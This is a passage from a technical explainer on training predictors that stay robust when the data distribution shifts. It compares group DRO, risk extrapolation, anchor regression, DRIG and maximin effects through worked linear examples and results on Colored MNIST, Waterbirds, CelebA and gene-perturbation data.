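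Neither set covers a change in the noise of Y, since v_Y is 1 in both training environments. If v_Y rises to 5 while v stays at 4, the risk of group DRO's predictor rises from 0.80 to 3.36. The causal predictor's risk is even higher, at 5, because it does not use X₂, which carries information about the extra noise.

### Colored MNIST

The same check works for a deep network if the weighted training environments reproduce the whole distribution. One example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset. They labelled each digit by whether it was in the range 0–4 or 5–9 and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that classifies shapes perfectly is still wrong 25% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label, with some exceptions. A model that relies only on colour is wrong 10%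 of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

The environments differ only in this error rate, so the arithmetic is the same as for the cows in two countries, with misleading colours in place of cows off grass. The extrapolated set spans error rates from 0.1 − 0.1α to 0.2 + 0.1α. The test environment has weights of 8 and −7, so the set contains it only if α is at least 7. The set includes signed measures at its lower end once α exceeds 1 and at its upper end once α exceeds 8.

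Training can produce a model that ignores colour even when the set is far too small to include the test environment. The worst-case error rate is 0.2 + 0.1α for a model that relies on colour and 0.25 for one that relies on shape, so the shape model has the lower worst-case error when α > 0.5. Group DRO, which corresponds to α = 0, favours the colour model.

Networks usually train on cross-entropy rather than the error rate, and they can combine both cues. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that the network can represent any function of shape and colour. For α below 3, the best predictor under cross-entropy is the one that would be ideal if colour erred at the upper-end rate, 0.2 + 0.1α. Once this rate exceeds 25%, which again means α > 0.5, the predictor follows shape whenever the cues conflict, but colour still affects its confidence. At α = 3 the rate reaches 50%, and colour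 carries no information. For α ≥ 3, the best predictor uses shape alone, because the set includes an environment where colour is useless and no predictor can beat the shape-only one there. Any α above 0.5 is therefore enough to give the right labels, and α = 3 is enough to make the predictor ignore colour completely, although the set doesn't include the test environment until α reaches 7.

The calculation changes if the training environments also differ in some other way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* includes a variant in which the two environments contain different proportions of the digits, and at the extreme have no digits in common. For instance, one environment has only the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, and the other only 3, 4, 8 and 9. In any combination, colour still gives the wrong label for 10% of one group of digits and 20% of the other, because the weights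 change only how common each group is. No α therefore produces a colour error rate of 90% in either group. Any extrapolation also gives one group of digits a negative probability.

### Shifted means and anchor regression

For linear models, there are general results on which interventions a method covers. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, study environments that shift the means of variables. An anchor A is an observed variable that influences the others but that none of them influences, such as the environment label. The model is

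(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA,

where H stands for hidden variables, B holds the causal coefficients, ε is noise and M says how strongly each anchor moves each variable. The anchor may act on X, on H or on Y itself.

If the anchor is the environment label, anchor regression splits the error Y − bᵀX into its mean in each environment and the variation around that mean. It minimizes

E[(variation)²] + γ E[(environment mean)²].

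This γ is a different quantity from the γ of Wang and colleagues. At γ = 1 the objective is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the objective penalizes nonzero mean error in each environment more heavily. In the limit the method becomes instrumental-variable regression, a standard method in economics for estimating causal effects. This limit gives the causal predictor if the anchor acts only on X and shifts it in enough directions.

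Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case risk over all test environments that replace MA with a shift δ from the set

{δ : δδᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}.

The shifts in this set have the same directions as those in training, and γ limits their squared size relative to the training average.

In their example, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the hidden variable H and the noise terms are standard normal, and

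X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y.

At γ = 5 the method covers shifts in X of up to √5, or about 2.24. If a test environment shifts X by t, the predictor bX has risk (1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1, which gives the following values.

| Predictor | b | Risk at t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
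| Causal predictor | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Anchor regression beats the causal predictor up to a shift of about 3.46, again some way beyond the range that it covers.

With these two environments, MM-REx would give pooled least squares at every α. One environment shifts X by +1 and the other by −1, so every predictor bX has the same risk in both, and the penalty on unequal risks is always zero. In the example with v = 1 and v = 4, anchor regression is instead the method that gives pooled least squares, at every γ, because all means are zero. Its risk at v = 100 is 8.67. Before choosing between these methods, a developer should therefore check whether the environments differ in their means, their risks or both.

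### Arbitrary changes in the noise

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, allow environments to change both the mean and the variance of the noise. Their method is distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It assumes a linear structural causal model whose coefficients stay fixed while the noise in any equation may change, including the equation for Y. Let S_e be the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment e. One environment, numbered 0, serves as a reference and must have the least noise, in the sense that S₀ ⪯ S_e for every e. DRIG minimizes

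R₀(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e (R_e(b) − R₀(b)),

where the ω_e are fixed non-negative weights that sum to one, such as equal weights. At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data.

Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all test environments whose noise satisfies

S_test ⪯ S₀ + γ Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S₀).

They also ask what group DRO covers in this model. If some environment m has the most noise, meaning S_e ⪯ S_m for every e, group DRO covers the environments with S_test ⪯ S_m. They say the covered set is not clear when no such environment exists. But because risk is linear in S, group DRO always covers at least every S_test that is ⪯ some mixture of the training matrices.

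The argument extends to MM-REx. If environment m has the most noise, it always has the largest risk, so the MM-REx objective is R_m + α Σ_e (R_m − R_e). The table compares the resulting sets, where μ_e is the mean noise in environment e. The anchor regression row assumes that each environment adds independent noise to the same baseline.

| Method | Test environments covered |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled least squares | S_test ⪯ Σ_e ω_e S_e |
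| Anchor regression | S_test ⪯ Σ_e ω_e (S_e + (γ − 1) μ_e μ_eᵀ) |
| Group DRO, if m has the most noise | S_test ⪯ S_m |
| MM-REx, if m has the most noise | S_test ⪯ S_m + α Σ_e (S_m − S_e) |
| DRIG, if 0 has the least noise | S_test ⪯ S₀ + γ Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S₀) |

Anchor regression multiplies only the means by γ, so its set lies inside DRIG's for the same γ ≥ 1. With two equally weighted environments, one noisier than the other in the sense of ⪯, MM-REx and DRIG are the same method, with γ = 2(1 + α), and Group DRO is DRIG at γ = 2. With more environments, MM-REx and DRIG differ because MM-REx extrapolates away from all the other environments towards the noisiest one, while DRIG extrapolates from the quietest one towards the average.

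A developer who has some data from the new environment can use it to choose γ and the weights ω_e. Shen and colleagues describe a version of DRIG that chooses them by matching the combined second moments as closely as possible to those of the test data. Unlabelled data are enough to compare the moments of the inputs. Without labels, however, the developer can't check whether the relation between the inputs and Y has also changed, so a close match on the inputs does not establish coverage.

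### DRIG on gene-perturbation data

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells. They selected the ten most active genes and predicted the activity of one from the other nine. They trained on 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of the ten genes perturbed. Hundreds of other environments each had a perturbation of a gene outside the ten. For testing, they used the 50 of these in which least squares fitted to the unperturbed cells did worst.

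DRIG's largest mean squared error over these 50 environments fell as γ rose, and changed little beyond γ = 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ, but its largest error stayed higher than DRIG's. Group DRO did worse than both. DRIG also had a lower error than either method in most of the environments. This ranking is what we would expect from the sets each method covers if the perturbations change variances as well as means. The test environments are those where least squares on unperturbed cells failed most, so they exaggerate the gain over it. This choice has less bearing on the ranking of the other methods.

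In a second test, Shen and colleagues predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients from 31 inputs. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on only 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG did better than pooled least squares, while anchor regression and group DRO did not. No training region had the least noise in the sense the theorem requires, so its basic form did not apply.

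### When the causal predictor has the best worst case

The causal predictor can have the lowest worst-case risk even if no intervention is very strong. Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the inputs independent of the hidden variables. They prove that if the interventions to guard against include even one of these, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the causal function f. In their formula for the risk of a predictor g, such an intervention removes the cross term between f(X) − g(X) and the remaining influences ξ on Y. The risk of g is then at least E[ξ²], which is the risk of f under every intervention.

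This result applies to the three-variable model, although it has no hidden variable in the usual sense. Christiansen and colleagues show how to rewrite such a model so that the noise in Y acts as one, since it affects both Y and X₂. The intervention do(X₂ = 0) cuts the link between X₂ and this noise. A developer who considers this intervention possible should use the causal predictor, if it is known, even though setting X₂ to its usual mean looks like a mild change.

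Without such an intervention, the causal function is still the unique best linear predictor if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. When the interventions are limited, its worst-case risk may be only slightly higher than that of the best linear predictor. In the three-variable model, the worst-case risk is V/(V + 1) for the best linear predictor and 1 for the causal function, a difference of 20% at V = 4 and about 3% at V = 34.

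Christiansen and colleagues also bound how far a predictor can be from f if its worst-case risk is no higher than f's. The mean squared difference between the two functions is at most 4 Var(ξ) under any of the interventions. The bound is loose in this example, where it equals 4 but the actual difference is at most 1/(V + 1). They also prove that a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a large set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than f's over any subset of that set. So a developer who overestimates the range of possible interventions gives up some accuracy but still does at least as well as the causal predictor in the worst case.

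The causal predictor loses its advantage when interventions affect Y or the hidden variables. In the example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, shifting H by t adds 4t² to the risk of the causal predictor but only 1.78t² to that of pooled least squares. In a similar model whose training data include shifts in H, they found that the causal predictor did worse than anchor regression and least squares at every shift strength.

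Shen and colleagues give an example in which Y = 2X plus noise, and an intervention adds correlated noise to both X and Y. If the second moments of the added noise grow in proportion to k, the risk of the causal predictor, 2X, rises by 0.030k. The risk of 2.12X, the predictor that DRIG approaches as γ increases, rises by only 0.021k. So the causal predictor isn't the best choice here, even for very strong interventions.

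A further limit for nonlinear models is that an intervention may produce inputs that never occur in training. No combination of training distributions gives these inputs any probability, whatever its weights. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if f could be any continuous function, no method can guarantee good worst-case performance on such inputs. For any predictor, some model is consistent with all the training data but makes the predictor's error on the new inputs arbitrarily large.

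Assumptions about f can restore part of the guarantee. Suppose the slope of f never exceeds K, the new inputs lie within a distance δ of the training inputs, and all the interventions are confounding-removing. A predictor that also has slopes of at most K and equals f on the training inputs then has a worst-case risk within 4δ²K² of the best possible. Linear models avoid the problem only because they assume the same straight line continues outside the data.

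### Directions that never vary in training

An intervention can also lie outside both sets because it changes something that never varied in training. Suppose v₁ is 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other, while v₂ and v_Y are 1 in both. The predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ has the lowest risk in each environment, and its risk is the same in both. ERM, group DRO and MM-REx therefore all choose it, at every α. If v₂ later rises to 100, the predictor's risk rises from 0.5 to 25.25.

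*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang) examines what a developer can still guarantee in this situation. In the paper's linear model, environments shift the inputs but leave the causal coefficients β* and the noise unchanged. The inputs may share hidden causes with Y. The training data determine β* only along the directions in which the environments shift the inputs.

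In the example, extra noise in X₁ passes through Y to X₂, so both inputs shift by the same amount. The developer learns from the resulting shift in Y that the two causal coefficients sum to one. If the developer also knows that the sum of their squares is at most one, the coefficients could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or any point on the line segment between them, so the developer still cannot tell from the data which input is the cause.

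If the test shifts take only directions seen in training, this ambiguity does no harm. Every model consistent with the data then gives the same worst-case risk, which is why anchor regression and DRIG can offer guarantees without identifying β*. For shifts in unseen directions, Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over the consistent models as well. This adds to the risk the term

γ′(C + ‖Rᵀb‖)².

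Here γ′ is the strength of the unseen shifts, ‖Rᵀb‖ is the size of the predictor's coefficients in those directions, and C is the largest possible size of the unknown part of β*. The sum appears because the true coefficients may point the opposite way from the predictor's.

In the example, C is about 0.71, and in the unseen direction X₁ rises and X₂ falls by the same amount. The predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ has no component in this direction, so the extra term is 0.5γ′. For the predictor X₁ alone, it is 2γ′. Choosing X₁ is better if X₁ is the cause, because the unseen shift then adds no risk. But the training data cannot establish that X₁ is the cause, and if X₂ is, the added risk is four times that of the equal-weight predictor.

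As the unseen shifts get stronger, the best predictor gradually reduces its weight in the unseen directions, and once γ′ passes a certain threshold, it sets that weight, Rᵀb, to zero. Even then, the achievable worst-case risk grows by C² for each unit of γ′. Anchor regression and pooled least squares usually keep some weight in those directions, so their worst-case risks grow faster.

Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on single-cell gene data. They used each of 28 genes in turn as the target, with the three genes most correlated with it as inputs. Each training set combined unperturbed cells with cells that had one of the three input genes knocked out. The test sets contained 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of cells with a different input gene knocked out.

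When none of the knockouts were unseen, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When 33% were unseen, both were already worse than ordinary least squares, and the method that Kostin and colleagues designed for unseen directions did better than all of them. Its lead grew with the share of unseen knockouts.

This seems to conflict with the results of Shen and colleagues, who also tested on perturbations absent from training and found that DRIG beat least squares. The training data may explain the difference. Kostin and colleagues trained on a single knockout, while Shen and colleagues trained on perturbations of all ten genes. Those ten perturbations probably varied every input, so perturbing a gene outside those ten could affect the inputs only in directions that had already varied. If the intervention of concern acts on an input that no training environment disturbs, collecting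 one that disturbs it is likely to help more than raising α or γ.

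## Training against mixtures of the environments

Because the worst mixture is always a single environment, the most direct way to train against the hull is to find the environment with the highest risk at each iteration and take a gradient step on its data alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each environment and changes it gradually.

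### The group DRO algorithm

Papers on group DRO usually call the environments groups. The procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the training data into m groups and give each group a starting weight q_e, such as 1/m.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
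4. Change the model's parameters by a gradient step of size η_θ q_e on the same example, and return to step 2.

In practice each step uses a small batch of examples. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

Predictor A from the earlier example has risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. If these stayed fixed, each group's weight would be proportional to exp(η_q n R_e) after n updates per group. At η_q n = 10, the weights would be about 4%, 11% and 84%. In real training, the risks change because the heavier weight on the third group lowers its risk and often raises the risks of the others.

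If the loss is convex in the parameters, Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of the parameters over T steps. In expectation, its largest risk exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

2m √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/T).

Here B_Θ bounds the size of the parameters, B_∇ bounds how fast the loss changes with them, and B_ℓ bounds the loss itself. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The guarantee does not cover deep networks, whose loss is not convex. When the algorithm draws repeatedly from a finite dataset, the guarantee applies only to the risk on that dataset.

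A developer who finds it too pessimistic to train for the worst single environment can penalize uneven weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) does this for speech models by subtracting λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from equal. The optimal weights are then proportional to exp(R_e/λ). With λ = 0.1, predictor A's weights would be the same 4%, 11% and 84%. The method approaches ERM with equally weighted groups as λ grows, and group DRO as λ shrinks.

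### Why the first experiments needed strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2019 on three datasets, each with an input attribute that correlates with the label in most of the training data.

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.
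- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show a blond man.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

Each combination of label and attribute forms one group, so there are four groups for each image dataset and six for MultiNLI. The table lists average and worst-group test accuracies in percent.

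| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, average | ERM, worst | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
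| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to classify at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. If every training risk is close to zero, so is the risk of every mixture, and changing the weights makes almost no difference. A network can get its training risks this low by relying on the background and memorizing the 56 waterbirds on land, which doesn't help it classify new ones. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, although group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

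Regularization prevents the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or stopped training after a few passes over the data. With ERM, the resulting errors fell in the rare groups, so the extra regularization lowered worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets. Group DRO spread the errors more evenly across groups. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty didn't.

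Even then, rare groups generalized less well than common ones. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave small groups more weight by adding C/√n_e to each group's training risk, where n_e is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

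### Groups defined by label and attribute

The choice of groups in these experiments had already put the shift inside the hull, so the results do not show that group DRO can handle a shift beyond its training sources. In the two-country example, the hull covers shares of cows on grass from 80% to 90%. Suppose the developer instead pools the data and divides it into cows on grass, cows off grass, camels on grass and camels off grass. Mixtures of these four groups can have any share of cows on grass from 0% to 100% and any ratio of cows to camels.

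If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the test environment lies outside their convex hull, and reaching it requires α = 7. The test environment becomes an ordinary mixture when there are four groups, one for each combination of label and colour. In the equal-weight mixture of these four groups, colour carries no information about the label, so the best predictor uses shape alone. If the two classes are equally hard, this predictor has the same risk in all four groups. Any other predictor has a higher average risk over the groups and therefore a higher maximum risk. Group DRO therefore ignores colour completely, without any negative weights.

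Experimental results are consistent with this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for ERM on these four groups. A model that uses only shape can reach 75%.

The developer needs to know the misleading attribute in advance and have it recorded for every training example, but not for test examples. Splitting by several attributes multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each. The hull covers the new country only if the pictures within each group keep the same distribution, so the cows off grass there must look like the ones in training.

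Some recent work redraws the groups during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often a language model currently solves them, and also shifts computing effort between the groups. By step 300 of training a model with 4 billion parameters, over 80% of the computing effort went to groups that held under 20% of the data. The groups represent difficulty rather than places or attributes, so training against their hull protects against a change in the mix of easy and hard problems.

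### Group DRO as ERM on reweighted data

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor minimizing the largest training risk is a stationary point of the risk on some mixture of the environments, that is, of a weighted average of the training risks with non-negative weights. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, removed one of the technical conditions and gave a short proof. If no such weighted average of the environments' risk gradients were zero at the minimum, moving in some direction would lower all the risks at once. The largest risk would then fall too, so the starting point could not have been a minimum.

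With a convex loss, every stationary point is a global minimum, so group DRO gives a predictor that ERM would also give on suitably reweighted data. This predictor will therefore use a misleading feature unless the feature is useless in the reweighted mixture. Colour is useless in the relevant mixture for the four-group version of Colored MNIST, but it is informative in every mixture of the two original environments.

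In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the three-variable model, where v₁ and v_Y are 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, ERM puts a weight of 0.909 on the effect X₂ if it trains on the first environment alone, 0.952 if it trains on the second alone, and something in between for any mixture. Group DRO gives 0.952, because the noisier environment always has the higher risk, while ERM on equal amounts of data from both gives 0.938. In a new environment with v₁ = v_Y = 0.1, the risk would be about 0.91 for group DRO, 0.88 for ERM and 0.10 for the causal predictor. Worst-case training over the wrong set can therefore increase reliance on the feature the developer wanted to remove.

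The result also holds if the developer subtracts a constant r_e from each environment's risk before taking the maximum, for example because some environments are harder than others. The constants determine which mixture the result applies to. Conversely, Słowik and Bottou prove that if a predictor is a local minimum of the risk on any mixture, it is also a local minimum of the worst-case problem when each r_e equals the predictor's risk in environment e. They conclude that worst-case training moves part of the developer's problem into the choice of constants, and that no single "unbiased" dataset is right for every purpose.

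The weights depend on the solution, and finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. A common shortcut is to give every group equal weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO, tuning both over the same range of penalties and stopping times. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with equal weights and 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, 83.3% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 64.8% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, equal weights also did worse than ERM, which reached 66.4%.

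Later results are less favourable to group DRO. Jeong, Kahng and Kim's *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports worst-group accuracies for eight datasets from SubpopBench, a benchmark for changes in the mix of groups. On average, simple reweighting reached 68.7%, group DRO 67.4% and ERM 57.6%. Group DRO again did much better than reweighting on MultiNLI (76.0% against 68.8%), but reweighting led on Waterbirds (86.9% against 78.6%). Reweighting is probably the better first choice for a developer with recorded groups, since it is simpler, and group DRO is likely to help most when some groups are harder to fit than others.

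### Where non-convex losses complicate the equivalence

For a deep network, a stationary point need not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with a single parameter w and two risks,

C₁(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw²

C₂(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw²,

where ε is small and positive. As w increases from zero, the first risk rises and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest at w = 0. The average of the two risks is indeed stationary at w = 0, but it has a local maximum there. ERM on the equal mixture would move away from the solution.

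Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case in which group DRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. So when losses are non-convex, there may be no reweighted dataset on which ERM finds the robust predictor.

It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. The problem cannot arise if each environment's risk curves upwards at the solution, because any mixture then curves upwards too. Słowik and Bottou suspect this is often the case for very large networks, but say the idea needs more evidence. These networks also tend to fit all their training data, and then regularization matters more than the weights or the worst case.

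### The maximin effect

Before group DRO, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, studied a closely related worst case for linear regression. Suppose that in environment e

Y = b_eᵀX + noise,

where the coefficients b_e differ between environments but the inputs always have the same second-moment matrix Σ. All variables have mean zero. The explained variance of a predictor βᵀX is the variance of Y minus the predictor's risk, which is

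V_e(β) = 2βᵀΣb_e − βᵀΣβ.

The maximin effect is the β that maximizes the smallest explained variance. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that it is the point b in the convex hull of the coefficient vectors closest to the origin, meaning the one with the smallest bᵀΣb.

V_e is linear in b_e, so its minimum over the environments is also its minimum over the hull of the coefficients. For any point b in that hull, no predictor can explain more than bᵀΣb, so no guarantee can exceed the smallest such value. The point b* closest to the origin reaches this limit. Every other point b in the hull satisfies b*ᵀΣb ≥ b*ᵀΣb*, since otherwise moving from b* towards b would give a point in the hull closer to the origin. The variance explained by b* is therefore at least b*ᵀΣb* in every environment.

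As an example, let Σ be the identity matrix and take two environments with coefficients (1, 2) and (1, −1). The first input has the same effect in both, while the effect of the second changes sign. The hull is the line segment between the two vectors. Its closest point to the origin, (1, 0), is the maximin effect, which gives the second input zero weight. If the noise is equally strong in both environments, group DRO instead gives the midpoint (1, 0.5), as does least squares on equal amounts of data from each. The table lists each predictor's risk above the noise level and its explained variance.

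| Predictor | Excess risk, environment 1 | Excess risk, environment 2 | Explained variance, environment 1 | Explained variance, environment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO, (1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| Maximin effect, (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Group DRO has the lower worst-case risk, but in the second environment it does worse than always predicting zero, which the maximin effect never does. The maximin effect is the solution of group DRO with r_e set to the variance of Y in each environment, so whether the predictor keeps the second input depends only on the choice of r_e.

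Effects that can take opposite signs are set to zero in this example but not in general, contrary to what Meinshausen and Bühlmann say. With coefficients (1, 2) and (3, −1), the closest point to the origin is about (1.62, 1.08). The second input gets a substantial weight, although its effect changes sign, because that effect is strongest where the first input's is weakest. This predictor explains a variance of 3.77 in both environments. A predictor using only the first input can guarantee at most 1.

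Dropping unstable effects is also different from finding causes. A treatment that helps patients in one hospital and harms them in another is a cause in both, but the maximin effect may drop it. A variable that Y causes can keep its weight because it predicts Y in the same direction everywhere. In the three-variable model with v_Y = 1, the best coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) at v = 1 and (0.8, 0.2) at v = 4. The theorem does not apply exactly, because the inputs vary more in the second environment, but every point between the two vectors gives X₂, which Y causes, a weight of at least 0.2. The causal coefficients (1, 0) lie on the same line beyond the second vector, so reaching them requires a negative weight on the first.

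If the hull of the coefficients contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero. No linear predictor is then guaranteed to explain any variance, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat this as a warning against ordinary regression on the pooled data.

In *Magging*, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) describe a simple way to compute the maximin effect. They fit a separate regression in each environment, then choose non-negative weights summing to one that bring the weighted average of the regressions' predictions as close to zero as possible. The second step has only one unknown per environment. Adding another environment either leaves the maximin effect unchanged or moves it closer to zero, so a few unusual environments can't inflate it.

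Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from 60 inputs. They split more than half a million training observations into three consecutive blocks. Least squares fitted the early part of the training period very well but did much worse on later data. The maximin predictor performed more evenly and held up on the later data. One series is weak evidence, but the failure of least squares there did not come from a shortage of data.

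### Larger sets without negative weights

If the distribution within a group changes, mixtures may not be enough, even with negative weights. Jo and colleagues point out that REx, like group DRO, keeps the distribution within each group fixed. Their method allows small changes within each group by placing a ball around its distribution P_e, containing the distributions Q_e within Wasserstein distance ε_e of P_e. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The ambiguity set contains all mixtures of distributions from these balls.

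Their version of the distance lets each example's features, taken from the input to the network's last layer, move by at most ε_e while its label stays the same. The radius ε_e is ε/√n_e, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has a ball ten times as wide. Training adds one step to group DRO. Before updating the weights, the algorithm moves each example's features within its ball in the direction that raises the loss.

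To test this, Jo and colleagues changed the rarest group between training and test. The table lists worst-group accuracies in percent, with and without that change.

| Dataset | Change in the rarest group at test | Group DRO, no change | With balls, no change | Group DRO, changed | With balls, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | digits rotated by 90° | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
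| Waterbirds | seabirds instead of waterfowl | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | glasses instead of no glasses | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The result is clearest on CelebA, where group DRO lost almost 30 points when the blond men in the test set wore glasses, and the balls recovered about 12 of them. On Colored MNIST, group DRO's accuracy varied by about 8 points between three runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The Waterbirds accuracies do not fall after the change, because the original test set contains mislabelled species.

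*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes GC-DRO, which reweights individual examples within groups and has a more flexible ambiguity set than the hull. Such reweighting could not have solved the CelebA problem, because it cannot produce a blond man with glasses if the training data contains none.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) also put Wasserstein balls around groups in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, but they move the inputs themselves. They used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with six groups defined by race and income. Education levels were evenly spread in training and followed their natural distribution in the test set. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy was 56% for group DRO and 61% for their method, with standard deviations of 4 and 6 points. When they varied the education levels in the test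 set more widely, the gap grew to between 15 and 20 points. Their method penalizes movement instead of fixing a radius. The best penalty was so small that the number of gradient steps probably limited the movement more than the penalty did, which makes it hard to say which distributions the trained model is protected against.

Jeong and colleagues take a different route, multi-expert DRO. The network has one shared set of features and a separate output layer, or expert, for each of the m environments. R_ij is the risk of expert i on environment j. Training minimizes

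Σ_i R_ii + γ max over i, j of R_ij,

so that each expert does well on its own environment and none does very badly on another. At test time, the method averages the experts' outputs or uses a small extra network to weight them.

The method takes the maximum over m² risks instead of m, which Jeong and colleagues describe as a larger uncertainty set. But the data still come from the same m environments, so the set of test distributions is no larger than the hull. With cross-entropy loss, the averaged output's risk on each environment is at most the experts' average risk there. The largest R_ij is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary worst-case risk over the hull, and the method is better understood as a different way to train against mixtures.

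It does seem to train somewhat better. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds. On the eight SubpopBench datasets, the average rose from 67.4% to 69.5%, or 70.0% with the weighting network. Group DRO with several output layers but without the cross-environment risks reached only 67.8%, so the extra layers alone do not explain the gain. Simple reweighting reached 68.7%, so the improvement over it is small. Across these papers, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds data ranges from 76.9% to 91.4%. That spread is wider than most of the reported gains, so regularization and tuning may matter as much as the choice of method.

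### Signs that the hull is the wrong choice

The clearest sign that a new environment lies outside the hull is a risk higher than every training risk, which cannot happen inside it. The training risks should be measured on held-out examples, since a network's risk on data it has memorized is too low. A developer without data from a new environment can leave out each training environment in turn, train on the rest, and apply the same test to the one left out. Passing the test does not prove that an environment lies in the hull, because a predictor can also do well outside it.

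If one environment holds nearly all the group weight throughout training, group DRO has become ERM on that environment. This may be appropriate if the environment contains the cases the developer cares about. But if a model trained only on that environment still has high risk there, the environment is probably noisy, and regret is a better target than risk.

The developer can also check how a suspect feature relates to the target in each environment. If grass predicts cows in the same direction everywhere, mixtures will usually preserve the link, and a model trained with group DRO will use it. If the data record the background, the developer can regroup the examples by label and background and keep the weights non-negative. If the background isn't recorded but the link is stronger in some environments than in others, negative weights can extend that difference until the link disappears.

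## Training against extrapolated combinations

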